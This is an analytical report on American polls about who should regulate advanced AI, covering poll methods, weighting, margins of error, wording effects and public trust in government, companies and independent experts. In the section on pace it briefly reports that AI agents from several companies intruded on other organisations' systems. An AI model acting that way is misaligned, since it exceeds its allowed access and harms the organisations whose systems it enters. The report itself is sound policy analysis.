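# What public opinion polls show about who should decide on advanced AI

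## How the polls are made and what they ask

In the United States, company executives decide when to train and release advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more powerful ones that companies are trying to build. Legislators and government agencies choose whether to limit those decisions. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos only to vetted partners who work on defence. The model can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes federal proposals circulating at the time, which differed on whether companies should have to submit such models for government review before release and whether states should keep the power to regulate AI.

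Pollsters have asked Americans about versions of this dispute since 2023. Their results bear on three separate questions: who should decide, whom people trust to decide well, and how fast development should go. Press releases and news reports often merge these questions.

### One person, three answers

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, asked voters whether AI companies should write their own safety standards and judge for themselves whether they meet them (self-regulation), or whether the federal government should do both (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). Fox News offered voters a longer list of options in December 2025: the tech industry, state governments, Congress, the president or no regulation at all (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

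In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) measured trust by asking how confident people were that the government would regulate AI effectively and, separately, that companies would develop and use it responsibly. They also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right speed. Fox News asked people to choose between two policies, careful development or a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China.

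A hypothetical respondent, Ruth, expects AI companies to cut corners whenever a competitor is close to a release, so she picks government standards. She also thinks that Congress understands little about the technology and that agencies move slowly, so she doesn't have much confidence in the government to regulate it well. And she thinks AI is advancing too quickly. Her views are consistent, because she prefers poor government regulation to letting companies regulate themselves. But one article could correctly count her among the supporters of government regulation, and another could correctly count her among the people who distrust government.

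Axios' *Exclusive poll*, an article on AIPI's first survey, treated two of these questions as one. In a single sentence, it said that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation and cited the share who did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. A person can distrust executives and still want no federal rules. The article later added that support for regulation does not mean trust in politicians to get the rules right.

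### The pollsters and their interests

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in 2023. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it said the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that it planned to use its findings to press lawmakers to act. TIME has described it as an advocate of "a more cautious path" in AI development. Its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs the AI Policy Network, which AIPI's website calls an advocacy and lobbying non-profit. Slingshot, the public relations firm that managed the launch, credits the polls with giving policymakers a "permission structure" to push for regulation in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*. AIPI publishes the wording of every question, so anyone can check its work, but an organisation with a policy goal chose which proposals to test and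 how to describe them.

The polling company YouGov ran AIPI's first poll, in July 2023. For the June 2026 poll, AIPI designed and administered the questionnaire itself. It found respondents through Cint, which runs a marketplace for opt-in panels (pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys). Cint's *ESOMAR 36*, a set of answers to standard questions from survey buyers, reports that over 800 companies supply respondents from more than 4,600 panels. Those companies recruit in their own ways and send invitations by email, text message or app notification.

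The AI Policy Institute defends the method by citing a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions word for word. It says the results closely matched, which is some reassurance about Cint's panels. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in and the wording was identical, so the check could not have detected errors that opt-in panels share or problems with the wording.

Pew, which takes no policy positions, surveys a probability panel, a standing group of respondents whom it recruits by random selection. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Pew draws households at random from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mails each a letter and a small payment, and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. Members answer surveys online or by telephone and are paid $5 to $15 for each one. People can't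 volunteer for the panel, and many who are invited refuse. Of the members invited to the February 2026 survey, 87% took part, but the response rate is 3% when everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out is included.

YouGov sells survey research to clients such as The Economist and CBS News. It also runs its own polls, including *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which it conducted in August 2025. Any adult living in the US can join its panel. YouGov invites a representative set of members to each survey and weights the results. Its interest is commercial because it needs clients and a reputation for accuracy.

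Fox News, whose audience is largely conservative, hires a Democratic firm, Beacon Research, and a Republican firm, Shaw & Company Research, to run its polls jointly. This gives each side a chance to object to slanted questions. The firms draw names at random from a national database of registered voters. In December 2025, most respondents spoke to a live interviewer by phone.

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Population | Source of respondents | Reported margin |
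|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 | Likely voters | Opt-in panels via Cint | ±4.2 |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 | Adults | Probability panel | ±1.6 |
| Fox News (Balara) | Dec. 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 | Registered voters | Random draw from a voter file | ±3 |

### Populations and weights

The three polls in the table sampled three different groups: adults, registered voters and likely voters. Adults include people who cannot vote or never do, and a poll of registered voters excludes only those who are not registered. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, and each pollster has its own rule for identifying them. A legislator worried about the next election has good reason to look at likely voters, but a sample of adults is a better guide to what Americans want.

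No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight it, counting some respondents for more than one person and others for less until the sample has the right mix of chosen traits. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break the results down by subgroup, show how much weighting changed the sample. AIPI weighted its 55 Hispanic respondents up from about 5.5% of the sample to 11%, so each counts roughly double, and its 185 Black respondents down from 18% to 11%. Of the 1,007 "likely voters", 823 (82%) said they had voted in 2024, and weighting raised that share to 95%.

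Weights can vary widely between respondents. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, used weights from 0.13 to 2.36. An answer with the highest weight counted about 18 times as much as one with the lowest.

### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of error measures how far sampling chance alone is likely to move a figure, usually at 95% confidence. If a pollster could repeat the same poll many times, about 95 results in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near one half, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), or 0.98/√*n*. For AIPI's 1,007 respondents:

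0.98/√1,007 = 0.98/31.7 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. This is larger than the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, because weighting counts some answers more than others and so makes the poll less precise. Setting 0.98/√*n* equal to 0.042 and solving for *n* gives about 545, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people.

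The gap between the number of interviews and the effective sample size varies from poll to poll, so the number of interviews is a poor guide to precision. Echelon Insights, another polling firm, surveyed 1,012 voters on almost the same days. Its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.7 points, which implies an effective sample of about 700. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,604 adult citizens around the start of that month and reported a margin of 3.5 points, which implies an effective sample of about 785.

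The margin of error is larger for subgroups. AIPI interviewed about 339 Republicans, which gives a margin of 5.3 points by the simple formula. If weighting reduces this group's effective sample size by the same proportion as the whole sample's, it drops to about 183 and the margin grows to 7.2 points. For the 362 Democrats, the margin is 7.0 points on the same assumption. A gap between the parties is subject to the error in both groups, so its margin is about 10 points (the square root of 7.2² + 7.0²). These margins are for an even split of opinion, where they are widest, and they are a fifth smaller at a split of 80 to 20. Even so, a five-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in this poll could easily be chance, and two parties that look alike in the poll could be several points apart in the country.

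### Who joins a panel

All this arithmetic assumes that weighted respondents answer like the people the pollster never reached. Pew Research Center tested this assumption in 2021 by giving the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, nearly 30,000 people in total, and comparing their answers with government data on 28 matters such as voting, health and work. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. Among adults under 30, the average error was 11.2 points for the opt-in samples and 3.6 for the probability panels. The probability panels did badly on one item, overstating 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that politically engaged people are more likely to join them. Pew does not use opt-in samples itself, so it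 has a professional interest in this result, though the benchmarks came from outside Pew. No government data exist on opinions about AI, so nobody can calculate the equivalent error for polls on who should decide.

Opt-in samples are unreliable partly because some people click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 respondents from the Lucid marketplace, which Cint owns. He asked whether they used a social network that does not exist, received payments from an agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Some 18% said yes to at least one. Removing them nearly eliminated the tendency to answer yes to everything and more than halved the advantage an answer gained from being listed first. Such checks can improve AIPI's data, but Mercer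 warns that many common attention checks miss most bogus respondents and wrongly flag some honest ones.

This does not make every opt-in poll unreliable. Courtney Kennedy, then vice president of methods at Pew Research Center, acknowledged in its *Q&A* that the two kinds of sample may give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a given topic. Figures for young people and for rare views are the least trustworthy. Good Authority, a politics site, describes a case in which an Economist/YouGov poll found that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust, while Pew's panel found that very few did.

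People who take online surveys for money may also be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, education and party. If so, weighting on those traits will not correct any resulting bias in answers about AI. No one has measured this effect in these polls.

### How the question is put

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out. This agreement bias inflates support on items like AIPI's "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", where the only choices are agree, disagree and not sure. Another AIPI item combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, so a person who accepts only one has no good answer.

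A forced choice, in which respondents pick between stated positions, removes the tendency to answer "agree". AIPI used this format for most of its policy questions, including the one on who should lead on safety standards. However, the pollster decides which positions are offered. A voter who wanted state governments in charge could say so in the Fox News poll, but on AIPI's question had to choose the federal government, the companies or "not sure". Small differences in wording also matter. AIPI's question described the government's standards as "clear" and used no adjective for the companies' standards.

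The order of answers and questions can affect poll results. Inattentive people favour whichever answer comes first, by an average of 7 points across 13 questions in Mercer's unscreened sample. Pollsters offset this by rotating the options, as Pew Research Center (2026) did when it asked about AI and jobs. Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Before AIPI asked who should lead, it asked five questions about testing and reviewing AI models, which included mentions of cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. This may have raised support for the government option, but measuring the effect would require a second version of the survey with the questions in a different order.

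AIPI reports that support for oversight persists across eight framings. It describes the design as split-sample, meaning that different respondents see different versions, but its crosstabs show nearly all 1,007 respondents answering each of the six oversight questions numbered 11 to 16. People who answer similar questions in a row tend to keep their answers consistent, so this is a weaker test of wording than using separate groups.

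Adding or dropping a middle option can change what the public appears to want. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a poll by the firm Public First in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace. If Public First had offered only "slow" and "accelerate", the 39% would have had to choose one of them or decline to answer.

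## The case that the public wants government rules and a slower pace

Several advocacy groups say the polls show a single, settled majority, spanning both parties, that wants binding government rules for advanced AI, rejects self-regulation and would like companies to move more slowly. The AI Policy Institute wrote of its June 2026 survey that "the same majority prefers binding oversight to the alternatives", whatever the framing, party, age group or gender. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), claiming that dozens of polls show voters "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI".

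### AIPI's polls from 2023 to early 2026

Advocates still repeat figures from AIPI's first poll, conducted in July 2023. Axios reported that 82% of the 1,001 voters surveyed did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. A majority of 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, while 14% were opposed. Asked about the pace of AI development, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

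In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,021 voters whether the government should regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. *New Poll* reports that 65% chose government regulation and 35% chose self-regulation. Among Republicans, 57% chose government regulation. A June 2024 AIPI release reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and 24% preferred self-regulation. The release describes the question as a forced choice among four approaches, but these two shares alone add up to 104%, so either people could back more than one approach or one of the figures is wrong.

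The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* covers two larger surveys from January and February 2026. In ten toss-up House districts, likely voters preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation by 81% to 8%. In eight states with competitive Senate races, the split was 81% to 6%.

AIPI found a majority for regulation every time, but its wording changed too much for these polls to show a trend. In January 2024 the majority was 65%, and the two answers added up to 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't choose "not sure". In June 2026, 62% preferred government-led standards, 24% preferred company-led ones, and 14% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the 62% to 72%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 65% because the two questions described different things.

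Better evidence of stability comes from a question that Pew Research Center has repeated in nearly the same form. The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It then held steady, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, while chatbot use spread to about half of adults. But someone can be concerned about AI without wanting a law.

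### AIPI's June 2026 survey

AIPI's main result comes from a question that asked likely voters to choose between two policies. The first would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against making bioweapons and evading human control. The second would hold users solely responsible for illegal activity and impose no new rules on companies. Voters preferred the first by 78% to 8%.

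AIPI then tested a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research shows that they would be safe. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. AIPI reads the second result as a "refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That reading seems right, and it contradicts Public Citizen's claim about prohibition. Daniel Colson, AIPI's founder, had told TIME much the same in 2024, saying that voters do not see stopping AI as an option, think it is risky to leave industry unrestricted, and want a "third way".

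Voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, as noted above. They also preferred required government review of new models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

The parties differed little. Among Democrats, 67% supported government-led standards, as did 61% of Republicans, a gap well within the margin of error calculated earlier. The AI Policy Institute wrongly claims in a chart heading in its report that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. In its own toplines, Republican support was 61% for government-led standards and 62% for required review.

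Only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, a policy known as preemption. Half would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law, and 20% would let states set their own rules. AIPI adds the last two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could just as fairly add the first two and say that 66% accept an end to state regulation, either now or once Congress acts. Preemption without federal rules to replace the state ones does look unpopular. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 59% of voters opposed a proposed ten-year bar on state regulation, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

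### Pollsters without a policy position

Organisations that don't campaign for AI rules have also found majorities who want the government to do more. In a 2024 Pew survey, reported in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. AI experts leaned the same way.

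The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among the few who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said too little. When the center repeated the question that summer, 68% said too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The Republican figure had been 53%, but with about 510 Republicans in each survey, the five-point rise could be chance.

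Annenberg also asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government. So the people who want more regulation do not all agree on which level of government should lead it.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Gallup report by Vigers and Lall, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain" safety and data security rules for AI even if that meant slower development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. The public also cared about competition, with 79% of adults saying it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, which has no obvious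 reason to want a slower pace. However, "maintain" implies that adequate rules already exist, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

Other Gallup results fit AIPI's reading less well. When Gallup asked who should write the rules and allowed more than one answer, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% chose letting each company write its own. On testing, 72% wanted independent experts to evaluate AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. AIPI's forced choice between government and companies offered neither independent experts nor industry-wide rules. Some of its 62% probably wanted someone other than the company to check its work, and the government was the only such option.

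### How many people think AI is moving too fast

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording of five national polls, including surveys by Quinnipiac University, CBS News with YouGov, and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The table adds Pew's February survey.

| Poll (2026) | What the pollster asked about | Too fast, or stop/slow | About right, or current pace | Democrats | Republicans |
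|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, Oct. 2–5 | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 21% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28 | Whether AI technology in the US is developing "too fast" | 64% | 27% | 76% | 54% |
| Pew, Feb. 17–23 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 19% | – | – |
| Fox News, Jan. 23–26 | Whether "the use of" AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 33% | 64% | 54% |
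| Quinnipiac, Sept. 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 14% | – | – |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept. 16–18 | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% | 37% | 68% | 41% |

The first four polls asked people to judge the present pace, and majorities of 59% to 71% called it too fast. At most 8% called it too slow, in the AP-NORC poll. Small design choices could account for much of the spread. The AP-NORC and Fox News questions included the middle position, while the Economist/YouGov question named only the two extremes and offered "about the right pace" as an answer. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Excluding them raises Pew's "too fast" share from 63% to 75%. One outlier is a 2026 Politico poll in which a large minority, 44%, thought AI was developing too quickly, according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans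 Want AI Regulated*.

The autumn polls also came after two events that Hendrix describes: AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace. The parties were further apart on pace than on AIPI's questions about rules, where AIPI called partisan differences "negligible". The gaps on pace were 22 points in the AP-NORC poll and 23 in the Economist/YouGov poll.

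### A slowdown, a pause or a ban

A voter may think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to keep up the pace because they expect Chinese companies not to slow down. In polls taken about a week apart, Quinnipiac and CBS News/YouGov asked what companies should do, and their results differed by 22 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so sampling chance cannot explain it.

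Wording probably explains much of the gap. CBS listed four speeds, from stopping to speeding up, and gave no reasons for any of them. Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing applied to "powerful AI systems" and only until someone could evaluate their safety, which makes the halt sound temporary and gives a reason for it. Most of the difference is in the share who chose "stop", which was 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's. The shares for slowing down were close, at 47% and 43%. The safety condition seems to make stopping acceptable to people who would otherwise resist it.

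Among the polls with a party breakdown, only CBS News/YouGov asked people what policy they wanted, and only in that poll did most Republicans not favour caution. Just 41% of them wanted companies to slow down or stop. Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the evidence that majorities of both want to slow it down is weaker.

Most polls on specific bans come from groups with a position on the issue. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and would permanently ban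 superintelligence. That term usually means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, but the bill's definition also covers systems that only match human abilities across many tasks. A single question about both measures cannot distinguish people who want a permanent ban from those who want a pause until there are rules.

The alternatives each poll offered help explain why the Data for Progress figure was 68%, while only 21% in AIPI's June survey chose a temporary ban over mandatory standards. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose one proposal. When AIPI paired its ban with no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Many people will accept a pause if the alternative is to do nothing, but most of them prefer regulation without a pause when a pollster offers it. Events between June and September may also have hardened opinion, but no pollster asked the same question in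 both months.

There is more agreement on conditions for building superintelligence. In AIPI's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The question used the agree-disagree format that inflates support, and it gave people no reason to disagree.

### Does the wording create the majority?

Critics argue that sponsors get these majorities by writing questions with only one respectable answer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, makes this case against Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). ITIF objects to a question that set help for American workers against incentives for tech companies that eliminate jobs, to loaded phrases such as an economy "already rigged for the elite", and to the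 final part of the survey, which tested how well messages about AI moved voters towards Democrats.

The criticism of those questions is fair, but Blue Rose also asked a plain question about pace, and 57% of 6,594 respondents thought AI was moving too fast (Blue Rose Research, 2026). That is lower than Pew's figure, so the partisan firm did not produce the larger majority here. ITIF itself accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

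ITIF's objection also applies to AIPI, which it did not name. AIPI has described its core mission as to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI", so it had settled on the conclusion before it asked the questions. Its 78% result also fits ITIF's complaint, because the option with standards mentioned bioweapons but no drawbacks, while the alternative was no regulation. AIPI says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question behind the 78% result did not.

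AIPI's other questions allow a partial check. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, six of which gave respondents some argument from each side.

| Oversight option in AIPI's June 2026 survey | For | Against, or for the alternative | Arguments from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, against no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
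| Focus on safety review, against focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Yes |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
| Required review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Government-led standards, against company-led | 62% | 24% | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

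Support varied by up to 19 points depending on the wording, but a majority remained in favour. It averaged about 66% across the six questions that included arguments, so most people still supported oversight after hearing that it could slow innovation or give officials too much control. However, all eight questions come from one organisation, AIPI, and one sample, and AIPI chose which objections to include. Support was weaker elsewhere in the survey when the objection mentioned China, with 55% in favour of shared safety standards with other countries and 26% opposed.

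Support for banning new data centres locally depends on the alternative offered. In polling by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 57% chose a ban over allowing data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres under AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated version. AIPI's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* interprets this as opposition to missing rules more than to the buildings. It also reports that guardrails produce majority support in both parties, but that finding comes from a third question, which had no option to keep data centres out. When they could choose between a ban and the regulated version, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%. The guardrails also included worker retraining, so the shift doesn't measure support for AI safety rules alone.

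A poll is a more demanding test when an opponent helps write the questions. In 2024, after critics attacked earlier polls on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten Californian voters still supported the bill. The poll is AIPI's best answer to the charge of slanted wording, though it covers only one bill in a state that leans Democratic.

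*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, went furthest in giving people the case against regulation. It asked whether AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, should have to pass tests by the government or an approved third party before use. Respondents first read alternating arguments, five for the proposal and five against, which experts from each side had reviewed. 79% then favoured mandatory tests and 20% opposed them. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

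The survey asked for opinions only after presenting the arguments, so it cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. It always presented an argument in favour first, and it drew its sample from opt-in panels, including Cint's. The proposal also concerned software for banks, employers and insurers, not the advanced models in AIPI's questions. This matters because the public's idea of AI regulation may be closer to the Maryland proposal. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey for the centrist think tank Third Way in which voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

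Majorities in the Maryland survey also found the arguments against government testing convincing, though. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire. The most persuasive objection, at 69%, was that testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power over AI and let them build in their own biases. Many of the people who went on to support government tests had also found this objection convincing.

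## The case that the public agrees on no one to decide

The mixed answers in the Maryland survey fit another reading of the polls, in which Americans want rules for AI but trust neither the government nor companies to set them, and disagree about who should when pollsters offer several options. The distrust and the disagreement need separate evidence, because someone can distrust every possible rule-maker and still clearly prefer one.

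### Confidence in the government and in companies

Pew asked the same two questions in August 2024 and February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times. More than 5,000 people answered each survey, so the five-point rise on the government question is larger than chance would normally produce.

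| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Opinion within each party moved much more than the totals. Distrust of the government fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats, who are now the more sceptical party. Distrust of companies fell by 7 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats, and the two changes cancelled out.

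Joe Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2026 one, so the obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Opinions of each administration's AI policy don't explain the Republican answers well. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so satisfaction with new rules can't explain much of their gain in confidence. The party gap had already appeared by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Democrats trusted the European Union more than the US to do this.

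A change of president doesn't directly explain why the parties also moved apart on companies. Perhaps people now associate the big AI companies with the administration, but Pew didn't ask about this.

But partisanship leaves much of the distrust unexplained. Even with their own party in the White House, 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government on AI. McClain and colleagues found in 2024 that many AI experts also lacked confidence in the government (53%) and in companies (55%). Distrust of companies was much more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those at private businesses (39%).

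How much distrust a poll finds depends partly on its wording. In the March 2025 survey, 47% had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, well below the 62% and 67% who lacked confidence in the US government. Some people probably think of more than federal officials when asked about "the U.S."

In May 2026, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Most Democrats and independents took this view, while Republicans were divided. Large majorities also thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers. However, respondents to the policy question were predicting what would happen, and people can want strong rules without expecting them.

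It seems common to want the government to regulate AI while doubting that it takes the risks seriously. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and most also wanted the government to write new regulations. The public also doesn't agree on which party to trust with AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

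### Trust in independent experts

Pew's respondents judged the government as a regulator and companies as developers, so the figures don't show that people would rather have companies in charge than the government. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) allows that comparison because it reports how much 2,036 people trusted various groups to do the same job, ensuring that AI "is developed with proper guardrails".

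| Group | Trust a lot or some |
|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 56% |
| Independent organisations | 54% |
| Non-profit organisations | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% |
| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% |

Fathom's summary reports that 35% trust "the federal government", but in the detailed results this figure is for elected officials. Federal agencies were trusted by 42%, so companies led them by 8 points, not 15. More Republicans than Democrats trusted federal agencies (50% to 40%), which matches the party pattern in Pew's 2026 survey.

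Fathom has a policy interest in the top result. It promotes independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems from outside both government and the companies. It concludes that Americans "reject the false choice" between government regulation and self-regulation. Its question described the experts as including people from "groups representing the public interest", which gives respondents a reason to trust them. No other group on the list got such a flattering description.

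Fathom's respondents were also unusually positive about AI. More were excited (36%) than concerned (33%), while only about one in ten adults in Pew's June 2025 survey were more excited than concerned. This may help explain why half of Fathom's sample trusted tech companies. The order of the groups is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Pollsters with no stake in independent verification have found similar support for it. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. But independent experts have no power to stop a release unless a law or a contract gives it to them. People who want experts to have the final say over companies therefore need a legislature to act, whether or not they trust it. None of these polls asked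 who should appoint the experts or enforce their findings.

### Americans compared with people elsewhere

Americans have little trust in their government to regulate AI by international standards. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. The share was 81% in Singapore, 49% in Germany and 39% in Great Britain.

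Japan, at 32%, and Hungary, at 33%, were close to the United States at the bottom. With about 770 respondents per country on average, differences that small could easily be chance. Pew's March 2025 survey, which overlapped with the Ipsos fieldwork, put American trust at 44%, 13 points higher. American trust is therefore low, but its exact level is uncertain.

Pew also found that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%), though they have no vote in the EU. Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about whether to trust the EU.

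### When pollsters offer several deciders

The Fox News poll of December 2025 is the best evidence that the public does not agree on who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The gaps between the top three are small enough to be due to chance. Yet eight in ten of the same voters favoured careful development over rapid development.

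Women and younger voters were especially likely to want a careful approach, but they were also the groups that leaned towards letting the tech industry monitor itself. A preference for caution is therefore a poor predictor of whom someone wants in charge.

Responses are scattered partly because polls offer several options. With five options, an even split would give each one 20%, so a majority for any of them would require unusual agreement. Fox News avoided this problem in May 2026 by letting voters rate more than one group. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51% wanted the same for the federal government and 39% for state governments. These shares add up to 144%, so the average voter wanted about 1.4 of the three groups to have a great deal of responsibility.

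Many voters, then, want companies and governments to share responsibility. But "responsibility" can mean the authority to make decisions or the duty to prevent harm. A voter who thinks AI companies should pay for any damage they cause could assign them a lot of responsibility without wanting them to write the rules.

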